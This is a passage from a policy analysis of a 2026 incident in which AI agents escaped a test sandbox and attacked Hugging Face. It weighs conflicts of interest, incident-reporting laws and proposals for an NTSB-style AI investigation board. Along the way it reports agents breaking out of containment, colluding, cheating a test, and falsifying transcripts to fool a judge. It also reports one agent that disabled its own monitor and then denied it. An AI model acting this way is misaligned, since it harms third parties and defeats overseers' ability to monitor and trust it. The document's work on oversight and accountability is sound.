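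OpenAI's technical report contains much that supports these critics. Many research workloads shared a login for the package server, and agents built their first message board without exploiting a security flaw. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July break-in, but the episode shows that agents were already using the site. Marcus called OpenAI's monitoring "very weak" and said it fell short of industry standards.

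Some of the evidence points the other way. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped in July by combining flaws the company did not know about. Each of the practitioners' examples involves one agent, while METR found that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents in the later wiki incident apparently had no sandbox.

A stronger sandbox would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without changing what the agents were trying to do. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack as an "offshoot" of a larger effort to cheat the test. Evan Peña of Armadin similarly said his own agent was "going to want to win at all costs". Axios quotes him in support of the view that breakouts are routine, but he is describing misalignment. Axios also reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

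"Containment failure" therefore explains how the agents got out, but does little to explain why they attacked. Precedents would make the attack less surprising but no less serious, and if breakouts were already well known in 2019, OpenAI had less excuse for being unprepared in 2026.

### What the parties stand to gain or lose

Some statements in a report matter mainly because of how a court might use them. Hutchins points out that hacking law depends on whether somebody "knowingly" broke into a system. OpenAI writes that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". This claim is legally convenient for OpenAI, and METR's account of the agents' instructions supports it.

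OpenAI also writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. This could be as useful to OpenAI in court as the first statement, but no outsider has checked it, whereas the first has independent support.

The injured party has interests of its own. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. He wrote that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response". The larger the event, the easier such a request is to justify. But he also asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study, which would let them judge its size themselves.

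Rivals' motives are mixed too. By 24 July, AI executives were publicly pressing OpenAI for details. They might have wanted to protect their own systems or to embarrass a competitor, but the request is reasonable in either case. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported breakouts of their own, which showed that the problem extended beyond OpenAI and also helped OpenAI by making it look less unusual. Like METR's earlier collection of incidents, these disclosures are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

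By September, safety had become a selling point. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, as saying that people need agents they can trust and that Meta was rapidly increasing its work on alignment. Sacks argued that customers already punish unpredictable models, so making them more reliable was good business.

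Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* explains that a slowdown could save the company billions in training costs but might also let rivals catch up. An investor could therefore expect Anthropic's warnings to raise or lower its value. By 1 December, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) was reporting that the company had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A stake that large is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it does not show whether the company is more likely to overstate or understate the dangers it warns about.

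### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation, including outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* uses the term for a dominant company shaping the regulation of its own industry. Regulatory capture differs from the capture of an inquiry, but it could lead to it if a company helped choose its own investigators.

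Sacks's charge predates both the plan and the July attack. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces it to October 2025, when Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 Sacks compared federal testing of models to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Neither comparison shows whether this plan would favour Anthropic.

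Part of the charge is sound economics. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $500 million spends 10%. A rule can therefore protect large companies even if it is well meant. Whether it does depends largely on who has to comply. Amodei's principles are about new frontier models, while Sacks objects that evaluators would also police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Readers can check who is covered in the text of a bill, without guessing at anyone's motives.

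The argument that companies should slow down by themselves is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so to some extent. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. But a company that pauses alone can't bind its rivals. Sacks suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI "agree not to build" superintelligence, and in the same post mocked the idea that they needed relief from antitrust law. Five days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows that the risk of being sued was real.

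Sacks also says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Hot Air goes further and alleges that Anthropic and people close to it control the evaluators it wants the law to rely on. To show capture, a critic would have to identify a finding that these alleged connections changed. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence against capture but doesn't disprove it. Personal and financial ties are still worth disclosing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column against playing down the July attack, discloses at the top that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. The column also says that the agents were after the answers to their test, which METR later found was not their main aim. That mistake was common in July and had nothing to do with the declared interest.

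### Telling capture from honest disagreement

A statement that serves the speaker's interests is weaker evidence, but it isn't necessarily false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI would say its monitor works if it does, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The claim then multiplies the odds that the monitor works by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who thought this 50% likely should now think it 60% likely. Now suppose a company would admit an embarrassing lapse half the time if the lapse had happened, and 1% of the time if it hadn't. The admission multiplies the odds that the lapse happened by 50, which moves a reader who started at 50% to about 98%.

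These probabilities are only illustrative, but the reasoning explains why OpenAI's account of the ignored alert in June deserves more trust than its claim about monitoring. It also explains why nobody should discard a report just because its authors had a stake in the incident. People with no stake mostly had no evidence, while OpenAI held the logs, Hugging Face knew what had happened on its servers, and METR had read the agents' reasoning.

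One way to help tell capture from an honest difference of opinion is to check whether a party reasons the same way when its interests favor the other side. Sacks opposes a system in which government approves models before release. Yet in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models and the company had to take them offline for everyone, Sacks defended the administration and said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The two positions may be consistent, since a national security order is different from routine approval. But it is fair to ask Sacks to explain the difference, and to ask Amodei whether Anthropic would accept the same rules if a rival had written them.

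Another sign is whether each side reports shared evidence that weakens its own case. OpenAI and METR disagreed about the agents' motives, but both reported that many agents already had the answers, which fits METR's account better than OpenAI's. A party that has settled on its conclusion in advance tends to leave out such facts, or to keep repeating a claim after someone has corrected it. By contrast, Anthropic withdrew its first verdict on its own models, even though that verdict was more flattering than the later one.

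Readers can also check whether a claim loses its qualifications as others repeat it. The falsified results in METR's transcripts, for instance, were small tests of ways to fool an automated judge. A campaigner who reports this as "AI agents deceived investigators" distorts the finding, as does a company that reduces it to "no effect on our monitoring". Both may believe their versions, since capture doesn't require bad faith, so the practical response is to restore the missing qualifications before arguing about motives.

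The most serious warning sign is an attempt to stop others from checking. Setting a narrow scope for an inquiry, or making future access depend on goodwill, can quietly prevent checks before the public argument begins. A company may have sound reasons to withhold a record. But if it also refuses to let someone with no stake in the outcome check it confidentially, and still cites the record in its own defence, the claim deserves very little weight.

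## Giving investigations a basis in law

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders investigate their AI incidents. A law could instead require them to report incidents, preserve the evidence, and accept investigations they do not control. Current AI laws deal mainly with reporting, and the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold.

### What AI laws require after an incident

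California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

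- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

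Nobody died in the July attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym tests hacking.

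Snow also spoke several days before METR learned that agents had falsified results in their own transcripts. That finding brings the attack closer to the fourth kind, although officials could still reasonably decide that such small tests of deception do not show a greater risk of catastrophe. The agent that removed its own monitor in October and told a programmer that it had not is a stronger candidate for the fourth kind. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report when it learns more but does not require it to.

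If OpenAI did report the October case, the public may never find out, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Legislators and the governor may see the reports, but their copies may lack whatever companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, and it need only contain anonymised, aggregated information, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack.

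To meet the reporting duty in SB 53, a developer only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. It does not have to explain the cause or supply any evidence. The law requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but it does not require them to keep the transcripts of an incident. It also does not provide for an outside investigation.

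New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it too is mainly about safety plans and reporting. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI reviewed reporting rules in the US states and the EU and recommended that lawmakers start requiring independent investigations, which suggests that no state had yet done so.

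Under one of the two sets of rules in the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and commits them to keeping incident records for at least five years.

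OpenAI notified EU authorities about the July attack. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely with one another. The Commission is allowed but not required to investigate. It may demand documents and evaluate a model, using independent experts if it wishes, and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so one could argue that it did not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model.

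The second set of rules covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. These rules come much closer to a proper basis for an inquiry. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days at most, investigate it without delay and cooperate with the authorities. It must tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. But the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties also would not cover a hacking test inside an AI company.

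| Law | Report | Preserve evidence | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days, for a narrow set of incidents | No rule for incident transcripts | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | No rule for incident transcripts | Not required |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Developers must document incidents, and the voluntary code sets five years | The Commission may evaluate a model |
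| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Within 15 days at most, once the postponed rules apply | Keep logs for at least six months, and do not alter the system before reporting | The provider investigates, and authorities can step in |

### Whether older laws are enough

Some legislators would rather use existing laws. At a House hearing on 2 December, the Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know where current law was inadequate before considering new rules, and cited the federal hacking statute and laws against fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can hold them to a standard of reasonable care. Johnson (2026) explains in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the hacking statute requires intent, so it is a poor fit for the many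 cases where nobody had asked the agent to break into anything.

Negligence law can reach careless testing, as Chilson says, but a lawsuit or prosecution is a poor substitute for an investigation because it ends once liability or guilt is resolved. Many cases settle before trial, and the evidence may never become public. State attorneys general can compel evidence, and California's has opened an inquiry into the July attack, but their job is to enforce the law, not to find out how training led a model to look for forbidden routes.

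Congress can investigate too. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congressional committees have subpoena power and can get attention quickly. But their members have policies to promote, and a committee's priorities can change with its chair.

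Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about events that matter to the value of their shares. These rules are a poor way to discover AI incidents, because an incident can badly hurt one person without affecting a large company's share price.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The seven recommendations in GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, correspond closely to problems that investigators met in 2026.

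| GovAI recommends that lawmakers | A problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | A stranger's caution kept AISI's incident from doing harm |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The July agents were in a test, and their first messages date from training |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR needed OpenAI's consent |
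| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The switch to a new server wiped the first message board |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies fear that frank accounts will help plaintiffs |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | Other developers learned of the July attack from the news |

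Attribution would be especially useful because it lets a victim start an inquiry that the developer would not have started. Developers could provide it by routing their agents' internet traffic through registered addresses, so that anyone who found an intruder in their logs could look up its owner. This would not work for an agent that had escaped through someone else's server, so a developer would still need its own records to settle the harder cases.

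OpenAI has also asked California to widen SB 53, though less far. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed test, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it covers near misses. But the test would leave out the message boards on OpenAI's own servers, since those involved no third party. It would probably also leave out the takeover of the German wiki, where agents posted on a public site and are not known to have taken anything confidential. An outside inquiry into either incident might have revealed, before the agents attacked Hugging Face, that they had a habit of colluding.

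### An investigator modelled on the NTSB

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI go further than GovAI on who should investigate. In a September article for The Guardian, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, they propose a federal body for serious AI incidents that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, investigations would open only when clear triggers are met and would stay within the incident. The law would also protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several inquiries at once.

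Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). When an aircraft crashes in the United States, its operator must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage, recorders and records until investigators take charge of them. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, so it can investigate without a company's invitation, and no company can decide which period it examines.

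The board still depends on companies for expertise. Under its party system, the investigator in charge invites organisations to take part if their staff, activities or products were involved and they can supply technical specialists. In an airline crash, these might be the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, takes part by right. The parties' specialists join groups led by NTSB staff and help gather and agree on the facts about, say, the engines or the maintenance records.

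Parties can propose findings, but they don't help write the conclusions. NTSB staff do the analysis, and the board's members vote on the findings and the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they must keep the evidence confidential during the inquiry. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party after the company released information about a fatal crash still under investigation.

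Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The bar applies to the board's analysis and conclusions, but NTSB rules allow courts to admit the investigators' factual reports. An injured person can therefore use the facts in court, but has to prove fault without the board's conclusions. This makes it easier for an engineer to admit a design weakness to investigators, because the board's conclusion about that weakness can't be used in the lawsuit.

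The party system has long had critics. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review of the NTSB's aviation work, warned that parties facing large lawsuits have interests beyond preventing another accident, and urged the board to draw more on independent experts. Parties also see evidence early, while victims' families and their lawyers cannot be parties. A manufacturer's engineer who knows the failed part better than anyone else in a group can steer it without saying anything false, through the tests he or she suggests.

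The main safeguard is that the parties often want different answers. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing argued that the evidence pointed towards the pilots, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. Boeing knew the aircraft best, but that was not enough to win the argument. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded in 1999 that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command.

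An AI inquiry would often lack this balance. In the July incident, OpenAI had built the models, run the test, designed the sandbox and employed the responders, so one company filled the roles that the manufacturer, the airline and the maintenance firm would fill after a plane crash. A board that copied the party system would have to find parties with opposing interests, such as Hugging Face, the designers of ExploitGym, and the cloud provider whose customer was attacked. It should also have at least one expert on model training who does not work for the developer, because none of the other parties could contradict OpenAI on that subject.

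Politicians can also misuse an independent board's name. In February 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, objected when House members presented a weaker aviation safety bill as carrying out the board's recommendations. WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that the board published a side-by-side comparison of its recommendations and the bill. The NTSB could respond this bluntly partly because it does not need the House members' permission to investigate future crashes.

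### Bills in Congress

Two bills would create boards of this kind. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the first in September. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the president would choose the board's five members, subject to Senate approval. Each would serve for five years, and at most three could come from one party. The NTSB is organised the same way. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ engineers and forensic specialists, and study near misses, but it would not assign legal fault.

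The board's remit covers AI-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Whether that would include the attack on Hugging Face, a private company that hosts AI models, depends on how broadly the board interprets "critical infrastructure". A test based on what the agents did, such as gaining administrator rights on someone else's system, would avoid that question.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would set rules on conflicts of interest and access to information. The board could not regulate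 or enforce anything. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that it would need a majority vote to open an investigation. Requiring a vote keeps the board from wasting effort on trivial cases, but a few members could also use it to block an inquiry that embarrassed the government or a favoured company. The clear triggers that Arnold and Llerena propose would make such blocking harder.

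Other bills deal with reporting and records. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, including attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. Commerce would have to tell Congress about the gravest cases within 48 hours. The bill Ted Lieu co-sponsored on shutting down dangerous AI systems would also require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Preserving records is probably the least burdensome useful duty in these bills, and it would let an investigator who arrives months late still work from good evidence.

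Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have two bills, neither of which provides for investigations. Gottheimer's office announced the first, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 9 September in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). It would set federal standards to help organisations find and stop unauthorised agents on their own networks. The second, the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a powerful model before its release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that this bill has gone to two House committees. The July attack happened in a developer's own tests and mostly involved an unreleased model, so a review triggered by release would not have come in time to prevent it.

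*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) could leave investigators with a weaker legal basis than they have now. It would license outside organisations to assess the safety frameworks of very large developers, but it would also override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that the override isn't tied to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency sections, the state laws would remain overridden with nothing to replace them.

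California has a safer way to avoid duplication. SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the state has designated the federal rule as substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal rule is later weakened and no longer qualifies, the state must withdraw the designation.

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber. Any that Congress has not enacted when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. At the December hearing, House Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies from January.

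### When a government stops its own inquiry

The United States has already tried a board modelled on the NTSB for computer security, and its history is a reason to be cautious about relying on one. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the plan in President Biden's 2021 executive order. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board brought together officials and industry experts under DHS, but it could not subpoena anyone. DHS asked Congress to give the board a basis in statute in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress did not.

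The board did some good work even without subpoena power. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft, one of the government's biggest software suppliers, could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its customers' email, and publicly called the company's security culture inadequate.

The board also had conflicts of interest. Its industry members kept their jobs, sometimes at companies that competed with those under review or sold products to protect against similar attacks, so members sometimes had to step aside. The government had interests as well. DHS ran the board and was one of several departments that Russian hackers had entered in the SolarWinds intrusion. Biden's order told the board to begin with that intrusion, but it began with a flaw in widely used software and did not examine SolarWinds. Officials explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely, which may have been the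 real reason.

In January 2025, after the change of administration, DHS dismissed the board's members. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had breached major American telecommunications companies, according to This Week Health's *Senate Democrats Push to Reinstate Cyber Safety Review Board Amid Cyber Threats*. The inquiry stopped, but the dismissals are weak evidence that anyone wanted to suppress it in particular, because DHS had ended the memberships of all its advisory committees at once. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes a letter in which four Democratic senators asked for the board's return.

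A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, since a department can't repeal a law, but a president could still weaken it. In May 2025 the White House removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair, before his term ended. A president could also leave seats empty until a board had too few members to vote. The ROOT CAUSE board would have another weakness, because it would sit inside an agency whose own lapses it might need to examine.

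Congress could reduce the damage in advance by requiring a board that closes an inquiry early to publish its reasons and pass its evidence to the relevant committees of both chambers. It could also let career investigators open a preliminary inquiry and issue preservation orders without a vote of the board's members. Keeping nonprofit investigators such as METR in the system would help too, because either could continue if a company cut off METR's access or the government dissolved the board.

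### Cost, expertise and speed

A public investigator would need unusual staff but probably not a very large budget. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days at OpenAI. Ten inquiries a year, each using ten times as much, would cost $40 million in computing, less than a third of the NTSB's annual budget of roughly $140 million. Salaries and secure facilities would add to this, and replaying a very large model could cost far more. Lawmakers could require developers to supply the computing, as OpenAI did for METR, provided the developers couldn't cut it off.

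Including near misses could raise costs. If developers had to report every time an agent tried a forbidden command, they might file thousands of reports a week. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, likewise favour a mixture that includes reports from the public. The wiki incident, which two outsiders found by searching the web, shows the value of such reports. A sensible arrangement would have developers log minor cases, report serious ones promptly, and face a full inquiry into only a few.

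Finding experts is harder than finding money. Few people can read a chain of thought, reconstruct a network intrusion and judge a training run, and AI companies pay those who can far more than a government does. Borrowing specialists from METR or a rival developer would fill some gaps, but they would bring their own interests. The party system is partly an answer to this shortage. Its critics advise keeping some independent experts on call, which matters even more in AI because most of the experts work for a handful of companies.

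At the December hearing Burlison also asked how well a regulation could work if it took two or three years to write, since the technology might look entirely different by then. SB 53 partly supports his point. The governor signed it in September 2025, and by July 2026 a major incident had occurred that its list of incidents did not cover. The list of harms went out of date, but a duty to preserve records and answer an investigator's questions does not depend on which model is current. Congress could put those duties in the statute and let an agency update the list.

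Slow inquiries are a separate risk. The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash, for example, took 20 months. A law could set a deadline for an interim account of the facts but not for the final explanation.

### Secrecy and safe harbours

Developers worry that a public inquiry would expose trade secrets or methods of attack. A confidential report to a regulator avoids that, but it prevents everyone else from learning from the incident. Aviation law has a compromise for cockpit voice recordings. The NTSB may not release the recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. An investigator of AI incidents could treat chains of thought the same way. Unlike in METR's investigation, the investigator would decide which excerpts to publish, not the company.

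The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. If every frank admission becomes evidence for a plaintiff, companies will write less down and report later. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours that protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a bond before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

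A simple model shows what a safe harbour would have to achieve. Suppose that a developer faces liability *L* once an incident becomes known, that someone else will expose it with probability *q* if the developer stays silent, and that the penalty for hiding it is *P*. A developer that cares only about money will report the incident if

*L* < *q* × (*L* + *P*)

If the chance of exposure is 20%, the penalty has to be more than four times the liability to deter a developer from hiding an incident. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which would be enough only if the liability were less than $250,000. A safe harbour that halved the liability for reported incidents would lower the required penalty to one and a half times the full liability. Better attribution of agents could lower it further. If it raised the chance of exposure to 50%, a penalty larger than the liability would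 be enough, even without a safe harbour.

Real companies also care about their reputation and their customers, and some have reported incidents when the law didn't require it. Still, the arithmetic gives lawmakers a reason not to offer generous protection while the chance of exposure and the penalties both stay low, because they would be giving up victims' right to compensation in exchange for candour.

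Whether the protection shields negligence depends on what it covers. The NTSB rule keeps the board's conclusions out of court but leaves the victim free to sue. A law that also protected the conduct under investigation could free a company from paying for damage it carelessly caused to a business such as Hugging Face. That would also weaken the company's reason to build a better sandbox.

American aviation also makes this distinction for individual pilots. A pilot who reports a rule violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal or caused an accident. A similar rule for AI could waive a fine for a developer that promptly reported a near miss or an honest mistake. It should not protect a developer that had ignored an earlier alert about the same agents or reported only after an outsider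 had found them.

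## Checking that findings lead to changes

An investigation can help prevent the next incident only if somebody acts on its findings. Outsiders can check this most easily when a recommendation states who must act, by what date, what counts as success, and who outside the organisation will verify it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it was improving its "ability to collect and monitor security logs". It gave no date or target, so it could truthfully report progress after collecting only slightly more logs.

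Aviation has better examples. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. A control mechanism in the tail had come apart because a small lock ring was missing. Following a recommendation from the NTSB, the manufacturer changed its manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism, instead of judging whether the old one is still good. Anyone with the manual can check that this change was made. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* records that the board closed this recommendation and two related ones in April 2026, 43 months after the crash.

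### How the NTSB tracks its recommendations

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but some recipients must respond to them. For instance, PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, acknowledges in *NTSB Safety Recommendations* that the law requires it to respond. The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967 and publishes the status of each one.

The NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists the statuses a recommendation can have. A new recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". When the recipient replies, NTSB staff assess the reply and the board's members approve a status. If the recipient plans a suitable fix, the status becomes "Open—Acceptable Response". The board marks the recommendation "Closed—Acceptable Action" only when the recipient has finished the work.

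If a recipient disagrees and persuades the board that the recommended action would not work, the board closes the recommendation as "Reconsidered". If the board isn't persuaded, it can mark the response unacceptable and keep pressing for action, or close the recommendation with that verdict on the public record. It uses "Closed—No Longer Applicable" for obsolete recommendations, for example when new technology has removed the problem.

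The CSB, which investigates chemical accidents in the United States, has stricter rules on timing. It accepts a planned action only if the recipient supplies a written timetable, and it counts silence for 270 days as an unacceptable response.

Investigators can also revisit old recommendations in later investigations. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the NTSB used its *Aircraft Accident Report* to reclassify the responses to at least six earlier recommendations as unacceptable. Two of those recommendations dated from 2003. Readers could see which dangers the NTSB had pointed out years before the crash.

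In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations. It recorded 67 closures as acceptable and nine as unacceptable. The resulting 88% success rate excludes open recommendations, which recipients can leave open for years by refusing to act. A recommendation's status also shows only whether the recipient did what the board asked, not whether doing so made flying safer.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI said they would change

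Nobody publishes a comparable list for AI incidents. OpenAI's planned remedies were outside METR's scope, so the company wrote its own list of things to fix. OpenAI labels several items "Changes made" even though it says it "is developing" them or that they "will" happen. The NTSB would class most of those as open.

The table sorts the main commitments. An item is in the second column only if outsiders can confirm that it happened.

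| Organisation | Done and verified | Reported done | Promised or under way when last described |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A public page of incidents; agreements with four outside evaluators | Research model shut down; package server removed from the research environment; monitoring of all internal uses that involve tools; a rule for pausing runs after severe alerts | Automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert; rules on who must hear of a warning and who may approve a restart; training agents to distrust instructions from strangers |
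| Anthropic | METR staff working inside the company | A search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases | METR's investigation of the four incidents; an evaluation by the consultancy Accenture |
| AISI | Published replays of its incident | Clean-up of what the agent left on the code-hosting site GitHub, with GitHub's help | Tighter control of internet access; monitoring of tests as they run; checks that tasks are solvable; an audit of past tests; a review by METR |

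The verified items all concern disclosure and access. They help outsiders find problems but don't stop an agent from attacking anyone. Among the technical repairs, the patches to OpenAI's package server come closest to outside verification. OpenAI says it worked with the software's maker, JFrog, to reproduce the flaws and check the patches, and JFrog has its own reasons to get them right.

There has been progress on some promises. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to monitor every use that involves tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company said it was doing this for all internal uses. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%. OpenAI will therefore always have a reason to cut it back, so the monitoring will need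 to be checked more than once.

OpenAI's internal safety group and a safety committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the fixes, but both are part of the organisation. CrowdStrike helped identify improvements, but its frank opinion of the fixes may stay confidential because OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers.

The best outside check so far is METR and Redwood's exercise against OpenAI's internal monitoring. By October, it had shown that one important remedy existed but still had gaps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will also assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls.

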